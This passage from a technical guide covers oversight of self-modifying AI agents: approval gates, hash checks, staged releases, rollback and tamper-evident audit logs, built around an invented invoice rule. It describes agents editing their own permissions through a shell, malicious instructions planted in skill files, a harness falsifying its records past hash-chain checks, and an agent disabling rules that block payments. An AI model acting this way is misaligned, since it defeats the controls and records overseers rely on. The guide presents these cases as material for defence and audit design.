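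An agent can use a shell, which lets it run commands on a computer, to undo these restrictions. In L3M, an agent with an unsandboxed shell can edit its own permissions with one command. But removing the shell entirely reduced success from 41.7% to 27.0% on 37 command-line tasks with three attempts at each. A sandboxed shell with no access to the gate or production credentials is a better compromise.

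### Prompts and memories outside the repository

Code controls work because code changes normally pass through the repository and a deployment, but prompt changes often don't. MLflow's *Prompt Registry for LLM and Agent Applications* advertises that non-technical staff can create and edit prompts without code. If they can also move the production alias, they can change how an agent behaves without a pull request or a deployment. A quick-start script from Databricks registers a prompt and then sets its production alias, with no review in between.

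According to MLflow, a separate registry is useful because a project may have many prompts, and one prompt's history is hard to follow among all the other changes in a repository. A company can use the registry and let only the deployment account move the production alias. Alternatively, the application can read a fixed prompt version number from a file in the repository, so that changing the prompt requires a reviewed change to the file.

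*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey based on 124 papers, describes skills as part of the machinery that carries out an agent's work. Many skills are text files, so they are easy to mistake for documentation. The survey cites *ClawSafety*, a study in which skill files became a trusted route for planting malicious instructions in personal agents. A repository rule that required review for program files but let anyone edit text files would miss malicious instructions added to a text-based skill.

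Memories are harder to control, since an agent may write dozens a day and use them immediately. It can help to keep two stores, a private one that the agent can write to and a shared one that only the deployment account can update. L3M treats its shared prompts similarly. An agent can edit its own copy, but only a person can publish the edits for other agents. This protects the other agents, but the first agent can still rewrite part of its own system prompt without approval, so L3M relies on limiting what that agent can do. For an agent that pays invoices, even the private store should hold only facts and preferences, and software outside the agent should enforce the payment rules.

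### Overrides and unapproved live changes

By default, administrators can bypass both GitHub's branch rules and its deployment reviews. A company can turn this off, but an administrator may be able to turn it back on, so any change to these settings should trigger an alert to the people who control the approval gate.

Authorised people still need a way to promote changes in an emergency. UT Austin recommends stronger identity checks, logging and a later review for emergency access. An emergency promotion may skip the usual wait for approvers, but the system should still hash the new version, save the previous one, and log who acted, why, and which checks they skipped. The log must be stored where that person cannot edit it. If the logging service is down, they can write the entry by hand and have a colleague confirm it.

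Some changes will reach production without using either route, for example when an engineer edits a database directly. To find them, the company has to compare what is running with what people approved:

1. At the start of each session, software outside the agent hashes the prompt, rules, skills, shared memories and tool permissions that the agent has loaded. It also logs the model version.
2. It looks for a current approval that matches each hash and covers that agent.
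3. If there is none, it alerts the on-call engineer and restores the last approved version, or stops the agent if it cannot do so safely.

The hashes must come from the running system, because production may be using a different version from the one in the repository. A daily comparison would require fewer checks but detect unapproved edits later. With 4,000 invoices a month qualifying for the tolerance rule, an unapproved edit could affect about 130 of them in a day. A daily comparison would also miss an edit that someone reversed before the check ran.

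AWS Agent Registry can help find unregistered agents, since AWS can now detect agents running on its AgentCore service across an organisation. It would not cover agents running elsewhere, and finding an agent does not show whether anyone approved its current prompt.

### The invoice rule changes after approval

Suppose the latest draft of the 2% rule has passed its tests. It accepts price differences of up to $25 per invoice and $50 per vendor per month. On Tuesday, the head of accounts payable and the technical lead each sign an approval for the version whose hash begins 3f9a. The release is due on Thursday.

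On Wednesday, an engineer asks the agent to tidy the rules file in the release folder. The agent deletes the monthly vendor limit, which looks redundant given the per-invoice limit. Deleting that one line raises the largest possible monthly loss from $20,000 to $100,000.

On Thursday, the deployment account hashes the file and gets a code that begins c07e. Neither approval matches that code, so the account blocks the deployment and leaves the current rules in force. If the approvals had named only "the price tolerance rule", the edited version would have gone live with two valid signatures.

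UT Austin recommends that a blocked action return a short account of the problem and a proposed next step. Here, both approvers would see the deleted line, the account that deleted it and the two hashes. They can restore Tuesday's file and deploy it under the existing approvals, provided these have not expired and the active rules are the same. Deliberately removing the vendor limit requires a new tier 3 proposal with its own tests and approvals.

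An extra space at the end of a line would have blocked the release too. The system can avoid such false alarms by converting every file to a standard format before the approvers read it and hashing only that version.

Suppose the correct rule goes live, and a month later an engineer deletes the vendor limit directly from the production database. No deployment takes place, so the check on Thursday's release cannot catch it. When the agent's next session starts, the software hashes the loaded rules and finds no matching approval. It restores the approved file and alerts the on-call engineer, and accounts payable checks any payments the agent made after the edit.

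## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing a change

Hash checks can confirm that production is running the approved version of a rule, but not that the rule works on live invoices. Tests rely on past or invented cases, and a vendor will eventually do something nobody thought to test. A company can limit the resulting harm by releasing a change in stages and deciding beforehand what would make it stop the release.

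### Shadow runs and canary releases

In a shadow run, the current agent makes every decision while the new version processes the same live cases, and software logs what the new version would have done. A canary release then applies the change to a small share of cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this order for safety-critical systems, with full release only after the team has tested monitoring and rollback.

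A shadow run of the invented invoice rule can cover all 10,000 monthly invoices because it makes no payments. Clerks need to check only the invoices on which the two versions disagree, which was 640 a month for the rule's first draft. But like replay, a shadow run cannot show how vendors will respond to the tolerance. For agents that can change records or trigger outside processes, Lonkar suggests that a shadow run, or a person's approval for each action, may be safer than a live trial. In the invoice rule's first weeks, the agent could recommend payments for a clerk to release.

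Companies with many users can learn a lot from a small share of them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company, first releases new versions of its support agents to 1–5% of traffic and then runs larger randomised comparisons. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends trying a new prompt on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if user satisfaction falls. Two days may be enough for a busy chatbot, but a trial on 5% of invoices would cover only about 33 invoices in that time.

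The company should set the stop conditions before the trial starts, because a team that has promised a release date can usually find an excuse for a week of bad results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also calls for stopping criteria set in advance when a language model's output influences what users do. Lonkar adds that someone must have explicit authority to stop the trial, and that the change must stay fixed during it, as in testing.

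A single measure can mislead. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent can raise its satisfaction scores by passing difficult customers to human staff. An invoice agent could similarly reduce its wrong payments by sending more invoices to clerks, so the company should also track how many it sends.

### What a 5% trial can detect

A trial on 5% of the 10,000 monthly invoices covers 500 a month. The agent gets 20% of invoices wrong, so the company should expect about 100 errors a month in the trial if the rule makes no difference. Chance alone typically moves that number by about nine (√(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 9), so 110 errors would be little evidence that the rule does harm.

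If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should stop the trial at about 115 errors. This threshold has an 80% chance of catching a rise in the error rate from 20% to about 25%, but it would miss a rise to 22% about 70% of the time. Detecting that smaller rise with 80% probability would take about 2,700 invoices, or more than five months.

The overall error rate is a poor way to detect the rule's mistakes, because the rule changes few decisions. A 5% trial would include about 32 of the 640 decisions that the first draft changed, and about two of those would be wrong payments. Two extra errors would be hard to notice among 100, but a clerk who checked all 32 decisions would probably find both. The company should check every decision that the rule changes during the trial.

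Rarer harm takes much longer to appear. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects a share p of invoices, the company needs roughly 3/p invoices:

| Harm affects | Invoices needed | Time at 5% | Time at full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 18 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 months | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 years | 3 months |

These times assume that somebody recognises the harm when it happens. No practical trial will reveal the rarest harms, so monitoring has to continue after full release. A full shadow run can find a one-in-1,000 mistake in nine days without paying anyone, provided the mistake is visible in the decision itself.

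The company should choose vendors for the trial rather than invoices, because the latest draft limits each vendor to $50 a month. A typical vendor sends ten qualifying invoices a month, so a random 5% of invoices would include about one of them every two months, which is too few to test the limit. Putting 20 of the 400 vendors under the rule would test it properly and cap the loss at $1,000 a month. However, invoices from the same vendor tend to be similar, so the 500 invoices would provide less information than the calculation assumes. The trial could also miss abuse. If four of the 400 vendors would exploit the tolerance, the trial would have only a 19% chance of including any of them.

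The company should compare the trial with other vendors' invoices from the same weeks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions can shift during a canary release, which makes a comparison with earlier results unreliable. A general price rise in March, for example, could make a harmless rule look bad.

The stop conditions for the invoice trial might be:

| Result | Response |
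|---|---|
| The rule accepts a duplicate, a changed bank account or a lapsed vendor | Stop at once |
| Any vendor collects more than $50 above its orders in a month | Stop at once |
| Clerks find three wrong payments among the decisions the rule changed | Stop and review those payments |
| The month ends with 115 or more errors in 500 invoices | Stop and look for the cause |
| Clerks receive a larger share of trial invoices than of other invoices | Hold the trial at 5% until someone explains it |

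Either of the first two results would mean that part of the rule is broken, so one case is enough. The 115-error threshold works only if the company checks it once, at the end of the month. Lonkar warns against repeatedly applying a test designed for a single check, since frequent checks make it more likely that a stop will be triggered by chance.

### Grounds for demotion

Measured harm is the most obvious reason to demote a change, but companies need to decide how much evidence to require. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permanently removes a skill once the upper confidence bound on its usefulness falls below zero, when even a favourable reading of the evidence suggests it does harm. This makes it less likely that a useful skill is removed because of chance bad results, but a harmful payment rule could lose money for months before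 there is enough evidence to remove it. A company should disable a rule on reasonable suspicion and apply the stricter standard only to deleting it.

Averages can also hide harm. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes skills whose average effect is close to zero because they help on some tasks and hurt on others. Its method splits these skills by the conditions in which they apply before removing any. If the invoice rule causes trouble with only a few vendors, the company may be able to keep the rule and exclude those vendors from it.

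A changed business rule can immediately make a learned change wrong. If the company signs contracts that require exact prices, the tolerance must be withdrawn even if it has never caused an error. Software updates can also make stored skills out of date. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark by Duan and colleagues built from 105 software releases, each of which made some stored skills outdated. The best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating them. Whoever changes a policy or a system should therefore look for the learned rules that depend on it instead of relying on the agent to notice.

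Disuse is a weaker reason to withdraw a rule, since a rule for year-end invoices may go unused for eleven months. But removing unused rules does reduce clutter. In one experiment in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), an agent that deleted skills ended with 31, compared with 312 for an agent that kept them all. A rule that has been idle for longer than its normal cycle should be disabled before it is deleted, in case somebody still needs it.

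A skill can also become unnecessary when a better model arrives. *Beyond Gain* (2026) describes a diagnostic that treats a skill as nearly redundant if the agent succeeds at least 60% of the time with it and keeps at least 85% of that success without it. A skill would qualify if the agent succeeded on 80% of tasks with it and 68% without it, although removing it would make the agent fail 12 more tasks in every 100. A payments team should require a much smaller gap. The paper also cites evidence that an evaluator that passes too many failures can stop skills from being retired, without any visible error.

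Newer rules may conflict with older ones. Agent Gym checks whether a new rule overlaps an existing one or has the same priority, and it lets only one rule act on a given part of the output. This prevents two corrections from changing the same part, but it does not determine which policy the company wants. Whoever approves the newer rule should decide at the same time what happens to the older one.

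Finally, the evidence behind a rule may turn out to be wrong. Suppose purchasing staff discover that the clerk who approved 540 of the 600 paid invoices misunderstood the contracts. The company should disable the rule even if nobody has reported a bad payment, because clerks with the same misunderstanding would not recognise one.

### Who may withdraw a change

More people should be able to withdraw a change than approve one. A mistaken withdrawal usually wastes some time, while a harmful rule can lose money every day it stays active. The clerks and engineers who notice a problem first often have no authority to approve changes. Under the invoice company's authority table, either approver or the on-call engineer can demote a payment rule without anyone else's agreement. The table could also let any accounts payable clerk pause one for two working days. Pausing the invoice rule would send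 clerks at most about 30 extra invoices a day.

The main objection is that withdrawing a change can break something. Suppose the agent learned a rule for reading one vendor's date format, and the company later approved a second rule that uses those dates to spot duplicate invoices. If a clerk switches off the first rule, the second may stop working for that vendor. The agent is then in a state nobody has tested, because it never had the second rule without the first.

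A list of which changes depend on one another would reduce this risk. When someone pauses a change, the software can send any case that relied on it to a clerk. One of the approvers then has two days to demote the change, narrow it or put it back. Only an approver should be able to end a pause early, because otherwise the proposer could turn the change back on. Pausing a guardrail, however, should still require both approvers.

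Software can automatically pause a change that meets a stop condition people have set, but the agent should only be able to request a withdrawal. Bugbot can disable its own rules after complaints, which is reasonable when a bad rule produces an unhelpful code comment. But an agent that pays vendors might disable a rule because it stops payments, even though stopping them may be the rule's purpose.

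People outside the approval process also need a way to object. Chen and colleagues propose that a challenge freeze or reduce a change's influence while someone examines the evidence, but they find that few systems do this. A vendor whose invoices keep going to the wrong queue should at least be able to reach a person who can pause the rule that sends them there.

### Disable, narrow, restore or delete

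| Withdrawal | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disable: keep the change on file but stop using it | The cause is unclear, or speed matters | Someone switches it back on without a review |
| Narrow: exclude the harmful cases | The harm affects an identifiable group | The new version needs its own tests |
| Restore the earlier version | A recent edit caused the harm | The earlier version may not fit the current system |
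| Delete: remove the content | It contains private data or malicious instructions | Staff lose evidence, and copies may survive |

Disabling a change is usually the right first step because it is fast and easy to reverse. The company can then investigate and choose a permanent remedy.

Restoring an earlier version takes more care. Agent Gym backs up the entire rule base before each modification, so restoring last month's backup would also remove every rule approved since. Staff should restore only the affected rule where they can. Model weights cannot be restored one rule at a time, so OpenAI had to replace the whole version when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

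The restored version must also match the system around it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back a model and everything it depends on, such as search indexes and data transformations, as one unit. Lonkar's list includes the format of stored memories and the versions of tools. If an engineer has since renamed the "vendor status" field, for example, an earlier invoice rule may match nothing.

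None of these steps stops the agent's earlier decisions from taking effect. The rule may have accepted invoices that are not due for another 30 days, and the payment system will still pay them. When staff disable the rule, they should search for its identifier to find those payments and hold them.

Chen and colleagues recommend quarantining a change and recording what came from it before deleting anything. If staff delete a bad rule first, they may lose the only record of what else it influenced.

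### Descendants

A descendant is a summary, rule, skill or copy derived from an earlier change. Suppose that after applying the invoice rule for three months, the agent saves a memory that "the company accepts small price differences" and writes a skill that ignores differences under $25 when checking monthly statements. Deleting the original rule changes neither the memory nor the skill, because the agent stores them separately and can use them without the rule.

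In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills that an agent had derived from harmful records still took effect after the records were deleted. They ran the same 25 tasks before and after the deletion. The harmful skills took effect in 40% of tasks before it and 32% afterwards, so 80% of the attacks made through these skills persisted.

Those percentages correspond to ten and eight tasks, so the 80% figure is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. It is not surprising that most of the attacks survived, since the researchers deleted the records but left the skill library alone. They also tested only one model and judged success by which skill the agent selected, without carrying out any live actions. The experiment clearly shows that deleting a source is not enough, but it does not show how often this causes harm in real products.

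Retiring unsafe skills is a more direct remedy. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested SafeEvolve on an agent that had saved unsafe procedures in its skills. SafeEvolve removes unsafe passages when the agent writes a skill. It also counts harmful outcomes for each skill the agent uses, and retires a skill if that count or its estimated risk gets too high, or if its usefulness gets too low.

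The researchers then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions, using two methods of learning skills. The rates they report correspond to these numbers out of 150 tasks:

| Version | Loaded an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 53 | 32 | 80 |
| SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 26 | 8 | 91 |

Retirement halved the number of tasks in which the agent loaded an unsafe skill. It changed the number of tasks involving actual harm by only two, which could easily be chance, and the agent completed 30 fewer tasks with retirement. On these figures, most of the safety gain came from SafeEvolve's other parts, and retirement removed much useful knowledge along with the unsafe steps.

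A more gradual version did better. It first makes a suspect skill less likely to be used, then quarantines it reversibly, and retires it only if the evidence against it keeps growing. With this version, the agent caused harm in eight tasks and completed 78. This version also checks that repaired skills still work, so the result does not show how much the gradual retirement helped.

Neither study tested a complete withdrawal. Ying and colleagues deleted the sources but not the skills, while Mao and colleagues retired skills without tracing what the agent had derived from them. To test whether a withdrawal lasts, researchers would have to remove a change and everything derived from it, let the agent resume learning, and see whether the behaviour returns.

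The withdrawn invoice rule could well return, because every payment it allowed is still in the company's records as an accepted invoice, and the agent could learn the same tolerance from them. The company should mark those payments and exclude them from future learning. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes another safeguard, which is to reject new skills that closely resemble ones removed as harmful.

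For the invoice rule, a withdrawal that covers descendants might go like this:

1. Disable the rule and quarantine every memory, rule and skill that lists it as a source.
2. Search for descendants with no recorded source, for example by running the agent on invoices with small price differences and seeing which ones it still accepts.
3. Retest each descendant without the evidence that came from the rule, and have the usual approver decide whether to keep it.
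4. Run the same invoices again a month later, after the agent has learned from new cases.

The second step can miss things, such as a summary that an employee copied into another system. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that a report on a withdrawal should list what staff checked and what they could not reach.

### Expiry dates and periodic review

Many changes become less useful or slightly wrong without ever meeting a ground for demotion clearly enough for someone to act. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that ASPIRE, a robotics system, checks a skill only when it enters the library and has no step for removing it later. Copilot's 28-day limit removes only memories that go unused.

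Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues propose a periodic review for Agent Gym. The system would flag rules that have matched nothing within a set time and rules that match often but produce poor corrections. It would also suggest merging overlapping rules. This needs caution, because *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* found that merging can weaken the specific conditions in which a skill applies. A merged rule is a new change and should go through the gate like any other.

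The first review should come early, because *SkillFlow* (2026) found that incorrect skills learned early can keep damaging an agent's performance. A payment rule might get its first review one month after full release and then expire every six months unless someone renews it. *SkillFlow* also found that a small set of well-revised skills works better than many separate ones. With a cap of 50 rules and 20 minutes per review, reviewing every rule twice a year would take about 33 hours.

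If nobody renews the invoice rule, it should lapse, and clerks should handle its invoices again. The company should spread the expiry dates over the year so that one missed meeting does not switch off 20 rules at once. It should also immediately check the affected rules whenever the model, payment system or purchasing policy they depend on is replaced.

The renewal should be a fresh decision based on live results. For the invoice rule, the head of accounts payable needs to see how much each vendor has collected above its orders, and a sample of the payments. If twelve vendors have each collected an extra $45 to $50 every month, they have probably worked out the limit. No stop condition would have caught them, but the company would have good reason to exclude those vendors or let the rule expire.

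## Recording promotions and demotions, and auditing the record

When the invoice rule comes up for renewal, the approvers need to know why the company adopted it, and the clerk who asked for it may have left by then. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar problem at a hypothetical bank. The bank's chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators have to search experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails to find out which version was live and who approved it. A promotion record keeps the reason for a change, the name of its approver and the version that went live in one place.

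### The promotion record

Some systems already keep parts of such a record. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* stores the case, the metric and the improvement that justified each promotion. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about company filings. Its registry keeps the original failures, the test results and the effect on protected cases for each version of a skill, even after the skill is retired. Software makes the promotion decisions in both systems, so neither has a human approver to record. The approval events that Ojewale and colleagues propose fill this gap by recording the decision's owner, reasons, scope and constraints.

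A full record for the invented invoice rule might look like this, with made-up dates and test results:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Change and version | What exactly went into force? | Price tolerance, version 3, hash 3f9a…: accept differences of up to $25 per invoice and $50 per vendor per month |
| Previous version | What did it replace? | No tolerance; clerks handled every rejected invoice |
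| Proposer | Who asked for it, and who wrote it? | A clerk (account ap-07) asked; the invoice agent drafted |
| Source failures | Which cases prompted it? | 600 invoices that the agent rejected in January and clerks then paid; one clerk approved 540 of them |
| Tests and results | Did it help without doing harm? | On February's invoices, 310 fewer needless rejections and no new wrong payments; all protected cases passed |
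| Evaluator version | What produced those results? | Test suite 12, hash e415… |
| Counterexamples | Where does it fail, and which drafts failed first? | Vendors can add up to $50 a month; approvers rejected version 1 and narrowed version 2 |
| Scope | Which cases can it affect? | About 4,000 invoices a month from 400 vendors |
| Authority gained | What can the agent newly do? | Accept small price differences without a clerk; largest possible loss $20,000 a month |
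| Approvers and reasons | Who accepted the risk, and why? | Head of accounts payable: the time saved justifies the possible loss. Technical lead: the conditions match the intended invoices, and the off switch works. Both signed on 3 March 2026 |
| Conditions | What limits did they set? | 20 vendors until 7 April, then all 400 if no stop condition occurs |
| Release | When did it go live? | 5 March, after the system blocked a different file, c07e… |
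| Expiry | When must someone decide again? | Review on 7 May; expires on 7 October |
| Rollback target | What should staff restore? | Switch off this rule and leave the others in force; rehearsed on 2 March |

If the team later finds a fault in the evaluator's tests, staff can use the recorded evaluator version to find every promotion that relied on them. Version numbers are safer than dates in file names. *SkillClaw* (2026), which saves an evidence file with each version of a skill, forbids dates in file names because an agent may edit the same skill several times a day.

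The company should decide who writes each field of the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that an auditor can't judge a record without knowing who wrote it and who could change it. The agent can describe the failure, but the testing account should record the results, the approval service should record the signatures, and the deployment account should record the release.

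Memories, rules and skills also need a field that lists what the agent derived them from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that 153 of 435 works dealt with the origins of stored information. Most of those only logged events and didn't link each item to the items derived from it, which deletion and rollback require. Li found that many skill libraries are only weakly connected to the runs that would show whether a skill still works.

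*CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a system whose agents write code for Ascend AI chips, makes that connection. Its knowledge base stores each lesson with run identifiers, software versions, pass or fail results and reviewers' notes. When later tests contradict a promoted rule, an agent records the contradiction and asks for human review. New evidence gets its own version or scope and never overwrites earlier evidence.

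### Demotions and rejections

Suppose that by August twelve vendors have worked out the $50 limit. The demotion gets a record of its own:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Change | What went out of force? | Price tolerance, version 3, hash 3f9a… |
| Trigger and evidence | Why, and how sure is the company? | Twelve vendors each billed $45 to $50 above their orders in May, June and July; no contract explains it |
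| Who acted | Who withdrew it, and who confirmed? | On-call engineer, 10 August; head of accounts payable, 11 August |
| Method | Did staff disable, narrow, restore or delete? | Disabled while purchasing contacts the vendors |
| State restored | What is in force now? | Clerks handle every rejected invoice; the other rules are unchanged |
| Affected actions | What did the change do, and what can staff repair? | 1,296 payments; 44 not yet sent and now on hold; $1,710 to recover from the twelve vendors |
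| Descendants | What did the agent derive from it? | One memory and one skill for checking statements, both in quarantine |
| Not checked | What could staff not reach? | Summaries that employees copied into other systems |
| Return | What would bring it back, or stop it returning? | A new proposal that excludes the twelve vendors; the agent may not learn from the 1,296 payments; retest on 10 September |

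Rejections need records too, because they may outnumber promotions. Over twelve rounds of updates, Ma and colleagues' system promoted only six of 33 proposed skills. It rejected one skill that improved the cases it targeted but split simple questions into needless steps. It held back another until the skill's trigger became stable and then used it, so a rejection record should state what could change the decision. *WikiSkill* (2026) logs the edit, score and outcome of every proposal, accepted or not, so that the agent can avoid repeating failed proposals.

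The first draft of the invoice rule would leave this record:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | What did the company refuse? | Price tolerance, version 1, hash a6d2…: accept any total within 2% of the order |
| Proposer | Who put it forward? | A clerk (account ap-07) and the invoice agent |
| Decision | Who refused it, and when? | Head of accounts payable, 10 February |
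| Reason and evidence | What was wrong? | 40 wrong payments in the replay of January; it accepted duplicates, disputed prices, changed bank details and short deliveries |
| Reconsideration | What could change the answer? | Keep every other check and cap the difference in dollars |
| Attempts | How many chances has the idea had? | One; it used one of the year's ten tier 3 tests |

An auditor can use the last field to spot a rule that passed only after a dozen tries.

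### Rebuilding the past from a log

The log of these records should be append-only, meaning that staff can add entries but not change or delete them. They correct a wrong entry by adding a new one. The August demotion therefore leaves the March promotion record unchanged. Eisenach and colleagues apply the same principle to whole agents in L3M, where rewinding an agent adds an entry to its log without erasing any, and retiring an agent removes its authority but keeps its log.

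Event sourcing goes further and treats the log as the original record from which software calculates everything else. Just as a bank can calculate a balance by adding deposits and subtracting withdrawals, software can work out which rules were active by applying every promotion and demotion in order. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, builds a whole agent this way. The log records each goal, rule change, model call and result as an event with an identifier, a type, contents and a time, along with who or what produced it and which earlier event caused it.

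A reader can follow these causes backwards from any result to its origin. In Nakajima's demonstration, the agent researched three companies for an investor and produced 671 events. Each claim in its memos can be traced to the supporting document and the model call that extracted the claim.

Nakajima calls rebuilding the agent's state from the log "replay". Unlike the replay used to test a proposed change, it involves no change to the agent. The log stores every answer from the language model under a hash of the full request, and the rebuild reuses those answers. In a strict mode, the software runs the agent's steps again and stops at the first event that differs from the log. If no event differs, this shows that the log accounts for what the agent did, though the model might still answer differently if called again.

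An auditor can also use the log to compare runs with and without a change. Software copies the log up to a chosen event, alters one thing and lets the copy continue. If the alteration comes at step 150 of a 200-step run, the copy needs new model calls only from that step on. An auditor could restart the invoice agent from its state on 7 April with the tolerance switched off, feed it the same invoices and list every payment that differs. The auditor would need a simulated payment tool and several runs of each version, as when testing a proposed change.

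Nakajima reports no test of whether this design improves an agent's work, although Nakajima's Regimes loop later used it to log each diagnosis, test result, promotion and rejection. Rebuilding takes longer as the log grows, changing the event format requires migration, and Nakajima leaves open how to order events from several writers. A company can avoid most of these problems by using event sourcing only for its promotion log, which may gain a few hundred entries a month.

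Auditors often need to know what was in force on a particular day. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores the period in which each fact held, so it can answer questions about a past date. However, it dates a change by the message that reports it, so it records "we migrated last Tuesday" under the date of the message. A promotion log should store both when a decision was made and when it was entered. If a rule went live on 5 March under an approval dated 3 March but not logged until 9 March, somebody should explain why it went live before the approval was in the log.

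### Hash chains and outside timestamps

Someone with access to the database might still edit an "append-only" log. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes entry 200, its hash no longer matches the one that went into entry 201. The person would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the edit.

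Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a log of 10,000 artificial events. They tried edits and deletions at ten positions, and a plain chain exposed nine of the ten. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on that one. Cutting off the end of a log is also hard to spot because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the start of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A person who controls both the log and the software that checks it can also rewrite old entries and recalculate the rest, or show different versions to different auditors.

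The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries regularly to someone the company does not control. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to do this:

| Where the hash goes | Whom the auditor must trust | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own protected storage | The company | Internal audits |
| A timestamp authority, which signs the hash and the time | The authority | Both sides accept the authority beforehand |
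| A transparency log, a public list that only grows | The log's operator | Both sides accept the operator beforehand |
| A public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | The sides cannot agree on an intermediary |

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise warns that if a company runs its own append-only log, others must still trust the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system, which publishes hashes on a blockchain, exposed every alteration they tried, including second versions of the log. They estimate that it costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. A company auditing its own invoice agent doesn't need a blockchain. It could send one hash a day to a timestamp authority and a copy to internal audit, which would leave at most a day's entries open to undetected rewriting.

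A timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It cannot restore an entry the company has lost, and it does not prove that the entry was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness falsify its own record as it ran. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, but the record's hash chain passed verification in all 28.

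Records can also be incomplete without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls out of its records on 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

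Careful reading misses many alterations to a record. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the AI reader that was best at telling altered records from clean ones noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean records. A human panel noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Comparing each record with a log kept by a separate program worked far better. Using rules fixed beforehand, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, and its check for invented text flagged none of the 84 clean records. An AI attacker that knew the rules found one way to evade them, repeating genuine sentences, which the researchers then blocked.

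The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the catch rate may not carry over to promotion logs. The reason for keeping a second log still applies. Zhao proves, under a simple model, that nobody can confirm a claim about every action from records that the audited party could leave incomplete. The invoice company could get its second log from the software that hashes the agent's rules at the start of each session, provided a different team runs that software.

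### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

A promotion record needs to include its source failures, but these may contain personal data. One of the 600 invoices, for example, might come from a self-employed electrician and include a home address and bank details. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but deleting an entry from the middle of a hash chain would break the chain.

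The usual solution is to keep the sensitive content in a separate encrypted store and put only its hash in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, erases the encrypted content when its retention period ends, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain still verifies because it never covered the encrypted content.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting only the event's key achieves nothing because the software can derive it again. The company must destroy or replace the batch key. They leave open whether doing so counts as erasure under the GDPR, since the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data still point to a person. Someone can also recover short pieces of data from their hashes. An eight-digit account number has only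 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. The software should add a long random value to the data before hashing, store that value with the content and delete both together.

Deleted data can also survive in copies. When a user asks LEDGER to forget a fact, it erases the fact and keeps a "tombstone", which records that a deletion took place but not the deleted value. Islam and colleagues warn that this does not remove the fact from earlier snapshots, cached responses or run logs. An invoice used as a source case may similarly survive in a test set, an evidence package and a backup, so the promotion record should list where its source cases were copied.

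An auditor can't rerun the original case after it is deleted. Before deleting it, staff can make an artificial invoice with the same $12 difference and an invented vendor, and check that the agent treats both invoices the same way. The log would then keep the old result, the artificial invoice and the reason for the deletion.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible and preferring metadata to full text. They also want access to the logs to be recorded, and warn against using the logs to watch employees. The invoice company has good reason to keep an approver's name, but much less reason to rank clerks by how many corrections they make. The company should keep a rule's promotion record for as long as someone could dispute a payment, even after the rule and any rules derived from it are no longer in force.

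### The audit

The auditor and the company should agree on the claim they are testing before anyone opens the log, a step Zhao adapts from professional assurance standards. A testable claim names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "We approve every change" could become "every learned change in force in the invoice agent from 1 April to 30 September had the approvals required by version 4 of the authority table".

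The audit itself has five parts:

1. Trace live rules back. The auditor takes the hash of a rule from the running system, finds the promotion record with that hash, and follows it to the tests, the source failures and the approvers.
2. Trace approvals forward. Starting from a signed approval, the auditor checks which version went live, when and where. For the invoice rule, this includes checking that only 20 vendors were under it before 7 April.
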